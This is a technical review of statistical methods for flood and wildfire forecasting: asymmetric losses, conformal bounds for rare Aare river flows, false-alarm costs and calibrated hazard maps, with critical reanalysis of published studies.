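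Averaging explains only part of the Swiss failure. In earlier work, Baste and colleagues found that this type of network could not predict flows above about 75 mm a day, although its training data included flows of up to about 180 mm. More training data, a different loss and changes inside the network each helped slightly, but none removed the limit. Even a loss that moves predictions away from the mean cannot make a network predict values that its structure rules out.

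### Losses that grow faster than the shortfall

The pinball loss grows linearly with the size of an under-prediction. Flood damage often grows faster than linearly. For example, a crest 1 m above a levee can do far more than twice the damage of a crest 50 cm above it. Hydrologists and statisticians have proposed several loss functions that also grow faster than linearly.

The simplest is squared error with different weights on the two sides:

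loss = τ × (y − ŷ)² when the prediction is too low

loss = (1 − τ) × (ŷ − y)² when the prediction is too high

The forecast that minimises this loss is the expectile at level τ. An expectile depends on how far outcomes fall on each side of it, whereas a quantile depends only on how often they do. At the 0.9 expectile, the forecast's average overshoot is nine times its average shortfall, where each average counts errors in the other direction as zero. At τ = 0.5 the weights are equal and the expectile is the mean.

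Tyralis, Papacharalampous and Khatami (2022), in *Expectile-based hydrological modelling for uncertainty estimation*, illustrate the difference between quantiles and expectiles with ten million simulated values from a distribution with a long upper tail, like that of river flows. The 97.5% quantile was 5.46 and the 0.975 expectile was 4.66. When they added 0.1 to every value above 5.46, the quantile stayed the same but the expectile rose to 4.70. They also used the expectile loss to fit three simple rainfall-runoff models to 511 river basins in the United States, without changing the models themselves.

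No loss targets the average of the worst tenth of outcomes, but this sensitivity to size makes an expectile a partial substitute. A forecaster can train a model to predict an expectile and can rank rival forecasts of it. However, an expectile's level is easy to misread. If outcomes follow a bell curve, the 0.9 expectile is only the 81% quantile, so 19% of outcomes exceed it instead of 10%.

*OmniCyRisk* (2026), a model of tropical cyclone damage, uses this loss with a weight of 5 on underestimates and 1 on overestimates, which gives the expectile at level 5/6. If the errors are bell-shaped, this expectile is about the 74% quantile, so a perfectly trained model would still underestimate about one time in four. The model works with the logarithm of the impact, so an estimate ten times too low gets the same penalty whether the true figure is 100 or 100,000.

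An asymmetric loss can still give little protection against under-prediction. *Statistical Downscaling of Daily Precipitation from ERA5 Atmospheric Fields to IMERG* (2026) trains rainfall models for West Africa with the absolute error plus an extra penalty for under-prediction. This penalty rises with how extreme the observed rain is for its location, but it never exceeds the absolute error. A millimetre of under-prediction is therefore penalised at most twice as much as a millimetre of over-prediction, and the prediction that minimises the loss can never be higher than the 67% quantile.

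**Power-divergence loss.** For quantities that cannot be negative, such as flows, ratios can matter more than differences. If the true flow is 100 and one forecaster predicts 50 while another predicts 200, both are wrong by a factor of two, but squared error charges the second forecaster four times as much. Pearse, Cressie and Gunawan (2024), in *Optimal prediction of positive-valued spatial processes*, study a loss that can reverse this:

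loss = [y × ((y/ŷ)^λ − 1) + λ × (ŷ − y)] / [λ(λ + 1)]

The number λ sets the asymmetry. At λ = 1, predicting half the true value costs exactly as much as predicting double. At λ = 3 it costs about 2.6 times as much. The best prediction is

(E[Y^(λ+1)])^(1/(λ+1))

At λ = 3, for example, this is the fourth root of the average fourth power. Higher powers give large outcomes more weight, so the prediction rises with λ, starting from the mean at λ = 0.

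**LINEX loss.** The name is short for linear-exponential. Cressie (2022), in *Decisions, decisions, decisions in an uncertain environment*, applies this loss to a river's crest, the highest level it reaches after heavy rain. If the forecast is too high, people may evacuate for nothing. If it is too low, people may lose animals, crops, homes or their lives. With a positive number a, the loss is

loss = exp(a(y − ŷ)) − a(y − ŷ) − 1

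When the prediction is too low, the exponential term takes over and the loss soars. When it is far too high, that term almost vanishes and the loss grows at a nearly constant rate. (Cressie writes the formula with ψ = −a.)

The best margin follows in a few steps. Let m be the mean of the possible outcomes, let the error be y − m, and predict m + k, where k is the margin. The average error is zero, so the average loss is

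exp(−ak) × E[exp(a × error)] + ak − 1

Raising k shrinks the first term and increases the second. The sum is smallest when the first term equals 1, which gives

k = (1/a) × ln E[exp(a × error)]

If the forecast follows a normal distribution with standard deviation σ, the margin is aσ²/2. Doubling σ quadruples this margin but only doubles the margin for a fixed quantile.

The table shows each loss applied to the 27 storms, first with six floods of 60 mm and then with one of those floods raised to 180 mm. The settings are arbitrary, so only the change from one column to the next is meaningful.

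| Loss | Best prediction, six floods of 60 mm | Best prediction, one flood raised to 180 mm |
|---|---|---|
| Squared error | 29 mm | 33 mm |
| Pinball, weighted 5 to 1 | 60 mm | 60 mm |
| Squared error, weighted 5 to 1 | 44 mm | 55 mm |
| Power-divergence, λ = 3 | 42 mm | 80 mm |
| LINEX, a = 0.1 per mm | 46 mm | 147 mm |

One extreme flood among 27 storms more than triples the LINEX prediction but does not change the pinball prediction. A planner worried about the worst case may want LINEX's sensitivity, but it also means that a single faulty gauge reading could determine the forecast.

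The problem is more serious with heavy tails. Tyralis and colleagues cite large studies in which the highest daily flow of each year fits a Fréchet distribution, whose upper tail shrinks only as a power of the flow. An exponential grows faster than any such tail shrinks, so E[exp(a × error)] and the best LINEX prediction are both infinite, which makes the prediction uninformative as a bound. The power-divergence prediction is finite only if λ is small enough (below 4 for the tail that Tyralis and colleagues simulated). An expectile requires only a finite mean, and a quantile exists even without one.

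### Choosing how much asymmetry

Someone must choose the parameter in each of these losses, whether τ, λ or a. Cressie bases the choice on a remark made by the head of the Insurance Council of Australia after the floods of February 2022. He said that typically only 3% of the money spent on such disasters goes on prevention and planning, and 97% on cleaning up. Cressie takes this split as a reason to predict the crest with its 97% quantile, which for a normal distribution lies 1.88 standard deviations above the mean. Setting the LINEX margin aσ²/2 equal to 1.88σ gives a = 3.76/σ.

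Suppose the best estimate of a crest is 5 m with a standard deviation of 0.5 m. Then a is 7.52 per metre and the forecast is 5.94 m. The resulting loss treats small errors almost evenly and large ones very differently:

| Size of error | Loss if the crest is higher than predicted | Loss if it is lower | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 m | 0.37 | 0.22 | 1.7 |
| 0.5 m | 38 | 2.8 | 14 |
| 1 m | 1,836 | 6.5 | 280 |

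The value of a has to change with the uncertainty of each forecast. If a forecaster kept a at 7.52 on a day when the standard deviation was 1 m, the margin would be 3.76 m, twice what the 97% quantile requires. The formula aσ²/2 is also exact only for a bell curve. For other shapes it is an approximation that works when aσ is small, and matching the 97% quantile takes an aσ of 3.76, which is not small. A forecaster who resets a each time to hit that quantile would get the same answer more directly from the pinball loss. The practical advantage of LINEX is that it is smooth, so it is easier to minimise in problems with many variables.

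The spending figures are a weak basis for the 97%. The quantile formula requires the added loss from one more unit of under-prediction and from one more unit of over-prediction, and total spending on clean-up and prevention doesn't measure either. The rule would also wrongly give a country that spent more on prevention a lower, less cautious forecast, and a country that spent nothing on prevention an infinite one.

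Dixit, Holan and Wikle (2024), in *Incorporating Asymmetric Loss for Real Estate Prediction with Area-level Spatial Data*, reviewed the alternatives and found "no general recommendation for choosing the asymmetry parameter". Some researchers ask experts. Others, such as Cressie, match a quantile, but they must then choose the quantile. Picking the parameter value with the lowest average loss fails because changing the parameter also changes the loss function. With LINEX, the loss on a given error shrinks towards zero as the parameter *a* does, so this method would always choose almost no asymmetry.

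Dixit and colleagues tried a more data-driven rule on house prices in the 21 counties of New Jersey. They combined the number and size of errors on each side into one score, plotted the score against the asymmetry setting and looked for a bend in the curve. They found two bends for each loss, one at a setting that put the predictions at about the 85% quantile on average and the other at about the 99% quantile. These correspond to pinball losses that penalize under-prediction about 6 times and 99 times as heavily as over-prediction. The data did not determine which setting to use. For a flood forecast, the choice would be between a bound that fails one time in seven and one that fails one time in a hundred.

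Pearse and colleagues show that λ has to vary with the uncertainty at each place on a map, even for a single agreed quantile. If the logarithm of the outcome is normally distributed with standard deviation s, the λ that gives the 90% quantile is 2 × 1.28/s − 1, which is about 4 where s is 0.5 and about 9 where s is 0.25.

### Predicting a whole distribution

A forecaster can leave the choice to users by predicting a full distribution for each day, from which they pick the quantile that fits their costs. Baste and colleagues tested three networks of this kind. The one with the best overall calibration predicts the centre and width of a logistic distribution, which is symmetric and has slightly heavier tails than a normal distribution. Another combines three asymmetric distributions, and the third is trained with the pinball loss to predict quantiles directly.

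None of them matched the original single-value network on the Nash-Sutcliffe efficiency, a rescaled squared error on which 1 is perfect. Their median scores were between 0.77 and 0.83, against 0.87 for the original. Their advantage was in the upper quantiles. On the Saltina river, where rain on two successive days exceeded the once-in-a-century amount, the flood peaked at about 87 mm a day. The single-value network predicted 50 mm, while the 99% quantile of the logistic network was 2 mm above the true peak. For two smaller floods, on the Reuss and the Allondon, the 96% quantile was the closest match.

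However, only about 67% of the 1,233 highest flows fell below the logistic network's 99% quantile. This could happen even if the quantile were correct. The test period contains about 1.34 million daily values across all catchments, and about 13,400 of them would exceed a correct 99% quantile. Those could include all 1,233 of the highest flows.

In a fairer test that used every day, Baste and colleagues recorded where each flow fell within its predicted distribution and sorted the results into 20 equal bins. The top bin should hold 5% of the flows, but for the logistic network it held about twice that. The stated 95% quantile was therefore closer to a 90% quantile, and the flows that exceeded it included many of the most dangerous ones. A conformal correction, like the one described for landslides, could raise the quantiles until coverage was right on average, but not specifically for extreme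 floods.

The training loss may have contributed. Baste and colleagues trained the logistic network on the continuous ranked probability loss, which Buchweitz and colleagues showed penalises a forecast that is too narrow less than one that is too wide. They noticed that training with it often favoured narrow forecasts over well-calibrated ones. The experiment cannot separate the effect of the loss from that of the curve's shape, because each of the three networks used a different loss. Two referees, Sandeep Poudel and Scott Steinschneider, raised this point in the public review of *The need for uncertainty* and asked for the losses to be swapped between the networks.

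### A warning agent that picks the quantile

A flood service still has to turn the distribution into a warning. Baste and colleagues trained a second network, the Flood Risk Communication Agent, to do this by trial and error. It activates only when the 85% quantile of the forecast exceeds the two-year flood, a flow the river reaches about once every two years on average. Each day it then selects one of 32 quantiles between 80% and 99.99%, and the flow at that quantile determines the warning category.

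The agent earns 100 points when its category matches the actual flood (a hit), earns nothing when the category is too high (a false alarm), and loses 5,000 points when the category is too low (a miss). Baste and colleagues compared the agent with the single-value network and with a rule that always uses the 99% quantile. They counted 1,303 floods with return periods of 2 to 10 years and 139 extreme floods with return periods of 10 to 100 years.

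| Event and method | Hits | Misses | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Floods: single-value network | 337 | 941 | 25 |
| Floods: agent | 605 | 566 | 132 |
| Floods: fixed 99% quantile | 704 | 338 | 261 |
| Extreme floods: single-value network | 21 | 107 | 11 |
| Extreme floods: agent | 22 | 83 | 34 |
| Extreme floods: fixed 99% quantile | 35 | 54 | 50 |

The fixed 99% quantile rule scores much better than the agent under the agent's own rewards, although the abstract reports that the agent outperformed simple fixed rules, including this one. Applying the reward points to both groups of floods gives about −1.9 million for the 99% quantile, −3.2 million for the agent and −5.2 million for the single-value network. The agent raised fewer false alarms than the 99% quantile.

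The rewards alone are enough to justify using a high quantile. Calling an extreme flood ordinary scores 5,100 points less than a hit, and calling an ordinary flood extreme scores 100 less. By the warning rule given earlier, the stronger warning is better whenever the probability of an extreme flood is above 100/5,200, or 1.9%, which corresponds to the 98% quantile. Since the network's upper quantiles were too low, the best nominal level was probably above 98%.

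Yet the agent chose the 95% quantile for most events. About 67% of its training batches contained no reward, which left it little to learn from, and small changes in the penalty for a miss made it avoid either misses or false alarms with almost no regard for the other. The referees Poudel and Steinschneider doubted that it improved on a fixed quantile. Baste and colleagues present the agent as a demonstration that needs better reward design. Given these results, a service would do better to choose one quantile based on its costs and check it on past floods.

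The table also leaves out much of the downside of caution, because it does not count false warnings on days without a flood. In every row, the hits, misses and false alarms add up to the number of floods that occurred, so the false alarms seem to be floods that the method placed in too high a category. Only about one in a thousand daily values was a flood. If a rule gave a false warning on just 0.1% of the other days, that would add about 1,300 false alarms, five times the 261 that the table shows for floods under the 99% rule.

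### What false alarms cost

Frequent false alarms are normal in flood forecasting. *A Hybrid Machine Learning Framework for Improved Short-Term Peak-Flow Forecasting* (Bertoli, Schröter and colleagues, 2026) checked simulations from the European Flood Awareness System, Europe's official early warning system, against river gauges in central Europe. The system detected 41% of the six-hour periods with high flow, and 69% of its alerts were false. It is designed for large rivers, but many of these catchments are small.

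Bertoli and colleagues report 87% and 13% for their own method, which adds a correction from a second model trained only on peaks. They apply the correction at peaks already identified in the test data. A forecaster would have to recognise peaks in advance, so the method would probably do worse in real use.

The direct cost of a false alarm is small. *Impact of cry wolf effects on social preparedness* (Sawada, Kanai and Kotani, 2022) cites an estimate that acting on a flood warning costs about 2% of the damage it can prevent. Under the cost rule given earlier, 1 − C/L, a service should then use the 98% quantile and warn whenever the chance of a flood is above 2%. About 49 out of 50 warnings issued when the chance is just above 2% would be false. The argument for fewer warnings is that people who have heard many false alarms may ignore a correct warning, which researchers call the cry wolf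 effect. The paper describes earlier work by Roulston and Smith, who found that the thresholds of actual weather warnings make sense only if this effect is counted.

Much of the evidence for the effect comes from tornadoes in the United States. In the studies that Sawada and colleagues review, tornadoes killed and injured more people in areas with a higher false alarm ratio, the share of warnings that turn out false. Telephone interviews also linked the actual ratio to how people responded to warnings. In a survey of 640 students, the odds of taking shelter fell by nearly 1% for each 1% rise in the share of warnings they believed were false. These are correlations, and places with many false alarms may differ in other ways, such as how easily people can see tornadoes coming.

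Other studies found that false alarms had little or no effect on how people respond to warnings. In LeClerc and Joslyn's experiment, participants used forecasts to decide whether to treat a town's roads against ice. Sawada and colleagues interpreted the effect as so small that reducing false alarms might not make people follow warnings more. PreventionWeb, a website on disaster risk, described the same research as the first evidence that false alarms contribute to people ignoring warnings. Both can be right if the effect is real but small. In another survey, people who thought false alarms were more common said they were more likely to protect themselves.

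Part of the disagreement may come from what researchers measure. *Emotional responses and perceptions of false alarms in flood warnings* surveyed 997 residents of Kyushu, Japan, and compared their answers with their municipalities' false alarm records. The actual share of false alarms was not significantly related to the share residents perceived. But residents who perceived more false alarms were less likely to evacuate, and this effect was weaker among those who had positive feelings about false alarms, such as relief. Most residents counted a warning as correct if the river reached a hazardous level, even if it did not overflow, so a forecaster who counts only overflows would record more false alarms than the public notices.

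*False Alarm and Near Miss Considerations* (Mackie, 2023), a briefing note from University College London, advises that people usually respond just as well to the next warning if they understand why the last one was false. The same is not true of repeated false alarms, although explaining them afterwards can make people more willing to accept them. This suggests that a service can reduce the drawbacks of caution by explaining its false alarms, without changing its warning threshold.

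Sawada and colleagues built the cry wolf effect into a simulation to see when it would matter. In their model, preparedness depends equally on a community's memory of past floods and its trust in warnings. Trust rises after a correct warning and falls after a false alarm or a miss. Over 1,000 simulated years, trust mattered most in communities with high levees, where floods are too rare to keep memories fresh, and it mattered more when forecasts were more accurate. The model assumes the effect, so these results are not evidence that it exists. If people do behave this way, the right quantile for a flood warning depends on how often the town has flooded and how its recent warnings turned out, and a loss that scores one flood at a time accounts for neither.

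## Bounds for floods rarer than the record

Regulators often require much higher confidence in a flood bound than 90% or 99%. The river Aare at Bern is a good test case because its flow records go back about a century. The average flow there is 122 m³/s, according to *Aare*, the gauge's page at the Swiss Federal Office for the Environment (BAFU). Suppose the city wants an upper bound on each day's flow that fails only once in 10,000 days, or about once in 27 years. The confidence level is then 99.99%, and the tolerated rate of under-prediction, α, is 0.0001.

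Such a bound changes daily with the forecast. It is low in a dry January and high when a wet spell coincides with snowmelt. A fixed threshold that the river exceeded as rarely as this bound would be close to the 30-year flood, which BAFU's *Hochwasserwahrscheinlichkeiten (Jahreshochwasser) Aare* estimates at 495 m³/s, with a 95% confidence interval of 461 to 530. That estimate is for the highest momentary flow, which is higher than the daily average.

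### Why the ordinary method answers "infinity"

Split conformal prediction, the method described for landslides, returns an infinite bound when there are too few calibration cases. With n calibration days, the new day has a 1/(n + 1) chance of producing a larger error than all of them, so if α is smaller than that, even the largest recorded error is too small a margin. A finite bound therefore needs at least 1/α − 1 calibration days:

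| Confidence level | Calibration days needed | Length of record |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 9 | 9 days |
| 99% | 99 | 3.3 months |
| 99.9% | 999 | 2.7 years |
| 99.95% | 1,999 | 5.5 years |
| 99.99% | 9,999 | 27.4 years |

These are minimums, at which the margin is the largest error in the record. The forecaster also needs other years of data to train the model.

Accounting for seasons increases the amount of data needed. Errors in January are a poor guide to errors in June, so a forecaster can give more weight to calibration days from the same time of year as the new day. The bound is then infinite whenever the new day's share of the total weight is larger than α. If only days from the same half of the year counted, five years of data would supply about 910 days, too few for a finite 99.9% bound.

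### Extrapolating from the largest errors

Pasche, Lam and Engelke get around this in *Extreme Conformal Prediction* by fitting a curve to the largest errors and extending it beyond the data. Their method has five steps:

1. Train a model to predict a high quantile Q(x) of the day's flow from the available measurements x.
2. For each calibration day, compute the one-sided score y − Q(x), as for landslides, with y now the actual flow.
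3. Choose a high threshold u and fit a generalized Pareto distribution to the scores above it.
4. Use the fitted curve to estimate the score that a share α₁ of days should exceed, and calculate a one-sided confidence interval for it at level 1 − α₂.
5. Add the upper end of that interval, instead of the estimate itself, to Q(x).

The first step can use any model that predicts extreme quantiles. *Neural Networks for Extreme Quantile Regression with an Application to Forecasting of Flood Risk* (Pasche and Engelke, 2022) describes one of those used for the Aare. It predicts a moderately high quantile by ordinary methods, then uses a neural network to predict the shape of the tail above that quantile from recent conditions. This model already extrapolates, and the conformal steps correct its predictions using days left out of its training.

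The generalized Pareto distribution plays the same part for extremes as the bell curve does for averages. For most well-known distributions, the amounts by which values exceed a high threshold follow it more and more closely as the threshold rises. Engelke, Gnecco and Sabourin (2026), in *Extrapolation in Statistical Learning with Extreme Value Theory*, give the formula. Among scores above u, the share that exceed it by more than z is about

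(1 + γz/σ)^(−1/γ)

The scale σ sets how spread out the excesses are, and the shape γ sets how heavy the tail is. A negative γ means that the tail has an end point, and a positive γ means a heavy tail with no upper limit. If a share p of all scores lies above u, the score that a share α₁ of days exceeds is

u + (σ/γ) × [(p/α₁)^γ − 1]

The shape matters a great deal this far out. Suppose ten years of calibration data give about 3,650 scores, the top 5% (182 scores) lie above the threshold, and σ is 15 m³/s. The score exceeded once in 20,000 days then depends on γ as follows:

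| Shape γ | Distance above the threshold |
|---|---|
| 0 | 104 m³/s |
| 0.1 | 149 m³/s |
| 0.2 | 224 m³/s |

With 182 independent scores, the standard error of γ is about 0.08, so chance alone could easily move the estimate from one row to the next. An estimate that is too low would make the bound too low, which is the dangerous direction, so the method uses the upper end of the confidence interval.

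BAFU's *Hochwasserstatistik Stationsbericht Aare* (2020) fits the same distribution to the Aare's peak flows rather than to forecast errors, using 122 peaks above 290 m³/s from 1974 to 2015. The best estimate of the 30-year flood is 547 m³/s, and the upper end of its 95% interval is 626 m³/s. For the 300-year flood, these figures are 697 and 899 m³/s, so the allowance for uncertainty grows from 79 to 202 m³/s as the extrapolation gets longer. BAFU rates the fit as poor for the largest floods, which the curve underestimates. The confidence interval does not allow for this error, because it covers the uncertainty from having few data points but assumes that the curve has the right shape.

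### Splitting the allowed error

The method can fail in two ways. The upper end of the interval may lie below the true quantile, which happens with probability α₂, or the new day's score may exceed the true quantile, which happens with probability α₁. Pasche and colleagues require that

(1 − α₁)(1 − α₂) ≥ 1 − α

The bound holds whenever the interval reaches the true quantile and the new day's score stays below that quantile. The first happens with probability at least 1 − α₂. If the new day is independent of the calibration days, the second happens with probability 1 − α₁, whether or not the interval reaches the quantile. The bound's coverage is therefore at least (1 − α₁)(1 − α₂).

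For the once-in-10,000-days bound, an equal split makes α₁ and α₂ both 0.00005. The forecaster has to estimate the score exceeded once in 20,000 days and use an interval with a 1 in 20,000 chance of falling short. An ordinary 95% interval would not satisfy the condition, since 0.95 times any probability is at most 0.95, below the required 0.9999.

The condition is sufficient but not necessary, and it makes the bounds too wide at moderate levels. For an 80% bound, an equal split gives 0.894 × 0.894 = 0.8, so the method starts from the 89.4% quantile and goes higher to allow for uncertainty. With plenty of data, the bound would hold about 89% of the time instead of 80%. The ordinary conformal method is better at these levels because it has enough calibration days and doesn't need a tail curve.

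More seriously, extreme conformal prediction loses the ordinary method's guarantee, which holds for any number of calibration days, given exchangeability. Its own guarantee is only asymptotic. Coverage approaches the target as the calibration set grows and the threshold rises, but the guarantee doesn't limit how far off it can be after ten years. Some loss of this kind is unavoidable because, as Engelke and colleagues point out, a method that assumes nothing about the distribution has no information where there are no data, so any guarantee there needs an extra assumption. Extreme conformal prediction assumes that the largest scores already follow the generalized Pareto curve closely. Lowering the threshold supplies more scores to fit but makes this assumption less likely to hold.

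During a run of wet days, one flood can produce several large scores in a row, and an interval that treats them as independent will be too narrow. In its own fit, BAFU counted only peaks at least 13 days apart.

### The test on the Aare

In simulations, Pasche and colleagues obtained finite bounds at confidence levels where the classical conformal correction gives infinite ones, but their bounds were too conservative at lower levels. They then tested the method on the Aare with ten years of calibration data and 38 years of test data, at confidence levels from 80% to 99.99%. They weighted the calibration days by season.

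The classical correction gave infinite bounds at the two highest levels, and also at 99.9% with five years of calibration data or less. At some of the levels where its bounds were finite, the river exceeded both those bounds and the model's uncorrected quantiles too often. The extreme version gave finite bounds in every case.

A classical bound can be finite and still depend on very little data. With ten years of equally weighted days, the 99.9% margin is the third-highest score, and a single three-day flood could produce all three of the highest scores. If the calibration decade had no large flood, the margin will be too small for a decade that has one. The fitted curve uses many more scores, so it depends less on any single event.

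The test is much more informative at 99.9% than at 99.99%. In 38 years, or about 13,900 days, a correct 99.9% bound should fail about 14 times, which is enough to reveal a large error in the rate. A correct 99.99% bound should fail once or twice. Even if a bound never failed, the data could rule out only failure rates above about one in 4,600 days, with 95% confidence and assuming the days are independent. Confirming a rate of one in 10,000 from this river alone would take about 82 years of data without a failure.

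### When the river changes

Pasche and colleagues left out the data after 1999 because the distribution had shifted. This is a fair way to test a method that assumes a stable river, but people in Bern need bounds for the river as it is now.

BAFU also found a significant break in the yearly flood peaks around 1993, with a confidence interval from 1973 to 1997. The yearly floods appear to have been larger since 1999, and the five largest between 1918 and 2020 all came in that year or later. In July 2021 the river reached 562 m³/s, which is in BAFU's highest danger level. Hydropower operation, regulation of the lakes upstream and the climate are all possible causes of the change, but BAFU could not identify the cause, so it declined to say how floods will develop.

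One of the models in BAFU's report treats the break as a jump of 44 m³/s in 1993 that raises floods of every rarity equally. Under this model, the 30-year flood was 474 m³/s before the jump and is 518 m³/s now, while 474 m³/s is now the 10-year flood. A fixed bound set from the earlier data would therefore be exceeded three times as often as intended, however carefully the planner had allowed for sampling error.

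A daily forecast may be affected less, depending on why the floods are larger. If the cause is heavier rain and the model takes rainfall as an input, its predictions will rise too. Large errors may still become more common, because models tend to make larger errors in floods and there will be more flood days. If the operators of the lakes now release water differently, the same rain leads to a different flow, and the old errors are a poor guide to new ones.

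Drift also makes a long calibration period less attractive. The ordinary method needs 27 years of held-out data for a 99.99% bound, and a period that long is quite likely to include conditions that no longer apply. Extreme conformal prediction can use a shorter, more recent period, but its confidence interval will then be wider. For example, BAFU's estimate of the 100-year flood from yearly peaks is 552 m³/s for 1918 to 2015, with an upper limit of 608. For 1974 to 2015 alone, it is 631, with an upper limit of 777.

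Updating the calibration data helps at ordinary confidence levels. In *A data-centric perspective on the information needed for hydrological uncertainty predictions*, Auer, Gauch and colleagues (2024) made conformal intervals for 531 US river basins, using a method that gives more weight to past days with similar conditions. When they froze the calibration data before a nine-year test period, coverage fell slightly on average, and most of the loss came from the 10% to 20% of basins where coverage was already lowest. On one river the intervals were reasonable in 2000 and invalid by 2004, although the model's predictions had barely changed. Adding new data just once a year halved the average loss.

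Other methods adjust the tolerated error rate as hits and misses come in. *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Time Series Forecasting* (2025) describes a shift in the data after which standard split conformal prediction covered about 84% of outcomes against a target of 90%, while adaptive methods stayed near 90%. These adjustments work because a daily 90% bound misses about once every ten days, so feedback is frequent. A daily 99.99% bound that failed three times as often as it should would miss only once in nine years, so it would take decades to notice the problem from misses alone.

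Data from other rivers can partly make up for the shortage of floods in one river's record. Auer and colleagues found that a basin's own record was enough for good intervals on average but not for peak flows, where adding errors from other basins improved coverage. But they tested two-sided intervals at 85% to 95% confidence, so their results are little guide to bounds meant to be exceeded as rarely as the one for Bern. Gharsallaoui (2026) also used links between basins in *Uncertainty Quantification for Streamflow Forecasting via Spatio-Temportal Conformal Prediction*, and got much narrower intervals with reliable coverage under a realistic shift over time. Both approaches assume that errors on other rivers help predict errors on this one.

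If only the frequency of different conditions changes, a forecaster can reweight past events to match the new mix. *Distribution-free flash-flood human-impact forecasting under temporal covariate shift* does this for 6,137 flash floods in Texas between 2005 and 2019, with the last two years held out. Rainfall totals and the elevation of the affected areas had shifted. Reweighting cut the false positive rate from 48% to 14% while finding a similar share of the harmful floods. But only 1.9% of the held-out events were harmful, and in the worst-served group of areas the data could guarantee only that the method finds at least 21% of them. The study estimates that forecasters would need records of roughly 50 to 100 more harmful floods to guarantee finding 80% to 90% in every group.

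## Flood and fire maps that limit the area missed

A bound on runout or river flow either holds or fails, but a hazard map can be partly wrong. A rule that counts only complete coverage would treat a flood map that misses 2% of the flooded land the same as one that misses 60%. Conformal risk control extends conformal prediction to such cases by limiting an average loss instead of the chance of any miss. For maps, the usual loss is the miss rate, or false negative rate, which is the share of flooded or burning pixels that the map doesn't flag.

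### Choosing the threshold

A model gives each pixel of an image a probability of being flooded, and the map flags every pixel at or above some threshold. Lowering the threshold can only add pixels, so the miss rate falls or stays the same while the flagged area grows. At a threshold of zero, the map flags every pixel, so it misses nothing. The task is to find the highest threshold that keeps the miss rate low enough.

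Nisfer, Iqbal and colleagues (2026), in *Conformal Risk Control for Sentinel-1 Flood Maps under Event Shift*, use the standard rule. Take n labelled calibration scenes, let R(t) be their average miss rate at threshold t, and let α be the limit on the average miss rate. The forecaster uses the highest t for which

(n × R(t) + 1) / (n + 1) ≤ α

The numerator adds up the miss rates of the n scenes and then adds 1 for the new scene, as if the map missed everything in it.

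To see why this works, suppose a forecaster already has the labels for the new scene and can average the miss rate over all n + 1 scenes, then pick the highest threshold that keeps the average at or below α. Under exchangeability, the new scene is equally likely to be any of the n + 1, so its expected miss rate is also at most α. A real forecaster doesn't know the new scene's miss rate and uses the worst possible value, 1. This can only lower the threshold, and lowering the threshold never increases the miss rate. If every miss rate were either 0 or 1, this rule would be the same as the conformal bound for landslides.

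Rearranging the rule shows how much the map may miss on the calibration scenes:

R(t) ≤ α − (1 − α)/n

With α = 0.10, the limits are as follows. The last column multiplies the average by the number of scenes.

| Labelled scenes | Highest allowed average miss rate | Equivalent number of scenes missed entirely |
|---|---|---|
| 9 | 0 | 0 |
| 10 | 0.010 | 0.1 |
| 20 | 0.055 | 1.1 |
| 50 | 0.082 | 4.1 |

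With fewer than nine scenes, the added 1 alone breaks the limit, so the minimum is the same as for a 90% landslide bound.

The last column also shows that the limit guarantees little about any one scene. With 50 calibration scenes, a map could miss the whole flood in four of them and still meet the limit.

### Next-day wildfire

In *Conformal Risk Control for Safety-Critical Wildfire Evacuation Mapping*, Dayan (2026) applied the method to forecasts of where a fire will burn the next day, with a 5% limit on the miss rate. The data are 18,545 examples from the United States, each a square of 64 by 64 pixels. The pixels are 1 km wide, according to *Next Day Wildfire Spread* (2021), which introduced the data set. The inputs include the current day's fire, weather, drought, vegetation, terrain and population density.

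Dayan trained three models on 70% of the examples, set the thresholds on another 15% and tested the models on the rest. LightGBM, a method based on decision trees, classifies each pixel separately. The other two models also use the surrounding pixels. One is a small U-Net, a common type of network for marking areas in images, and the other is a hybrid network that adds links between neighbouring parts of the image.

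| Model | Fire caught at a threshold of 0.5 | Calibrated threshold | Fire caught after calibration | Share of map flagged after calibration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LightGBM | 7.2% | 0.003 | 94.1% | 62.6% |
| U-Net | 39.0% | 0.002 | 94.7% | 14.9% |
| Hybrid | 71.5% | 0.022 | 94.8% | 15.1% |

Calibration brought all three models to nearly the same miss rate, but the amount of land flagged depended on the quality of the model. The weakest model flagged about four times as much land as the other two.

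If the model's probabilities are accurate, the warning rule given earlier implies that a threshold of 0.002 suits someone for whom missing a fire pixel is about 500 times as bad as a false alarm. That ratio follows from the 5% limit and the model rather than being chosen.

The hybrid's large lead at the 0.5 threshold comes partly from its training. Dayan's loss for this network weighted fire pixels eight times as heavily as other pixels, which raises all its probabilities. The hybrid is slightly worse than the U-Net at ranking fire pixels above other pixels, and after calibration the two flag almost the same area.

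Dayan describes the result as a guarantee of at least 95% coverage, but the measured miss rates of 5.9%, 5.3% and 5.2% all exceed the implied 5% limit. Chance could explain the excess, since the margins of error are about one percentage point. Like conformal coverage, the limit also holds only on average, so a single test can slightly exceed it.

A more serious problem is that Dayan pooled the fire pixels from all the calibration images and set the threshold so that about 5% of them fell below it. This treats every pixel as a separate case, although neighbouring pixels tend to burn together. It also lets large fires dominate the miss rate. If the data contain one fire of 950 pixels and five fires of 10 pixels each, a map that catches the large fire and misses the five small ones has a pooled miss rate of 5% but an average miss rate per fire of 83%.

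Dayan acknowledges the problem and proposes calibrating on each image's miss rate instead. With 2,781 calibration images, the allowed average would be 4.97%, so the correction for sample size would be very small. The miss rate may still vary widely between images. In one of the four test examples Dayan shows, the calibrated map missed 17% of the fire.

Dayan says fire covers about 5% of the pixels, but the results imply a smaller share. At a threshold of 0.5, the U-Net flagged 0.7% of the map and caught 39% of the fire, so fire can cover at most about 2% of the map. Another of Dayan's calculations implies about 1.3%. At that share, an average square of 64 by 64 km would contain about 50 km² of fire. The calibrated U-Net would flag about 610 km² of the square, and LightGBM about 2,560 km².

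Zones this wide create other dangers. Dayan warns of shadow evacuation, in which people outside the official zone also leave, clog the roads and may trap those in real danger. Beyond some width, enlarging a zone also puts people at risk, and a limit on the miss rate does not prevent this.

The miss rate also gives a pixel of empty forest the same weight as a pixel containing a village. A planner could instead weight each pixel by its population. The threshold rule would still work, because the weighted miss rate also lies between 0 and 1 and never rises when the threshold falls.

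Dayan also tried three zones instead of two, sorting pixels into "safe", "monitor" and "evacuate", with the middle zone going to human reviewers. The method limits a weighted error in which a miss counts five times as much as a false alarm, and it allows for fire becoming up to 10% more or less common. Because fire is so rare, the boundary of the safe zone was only about 0.02. The allowance lowered it by about the same amount, to zero, so no pixel in any of the maps counted as safe.

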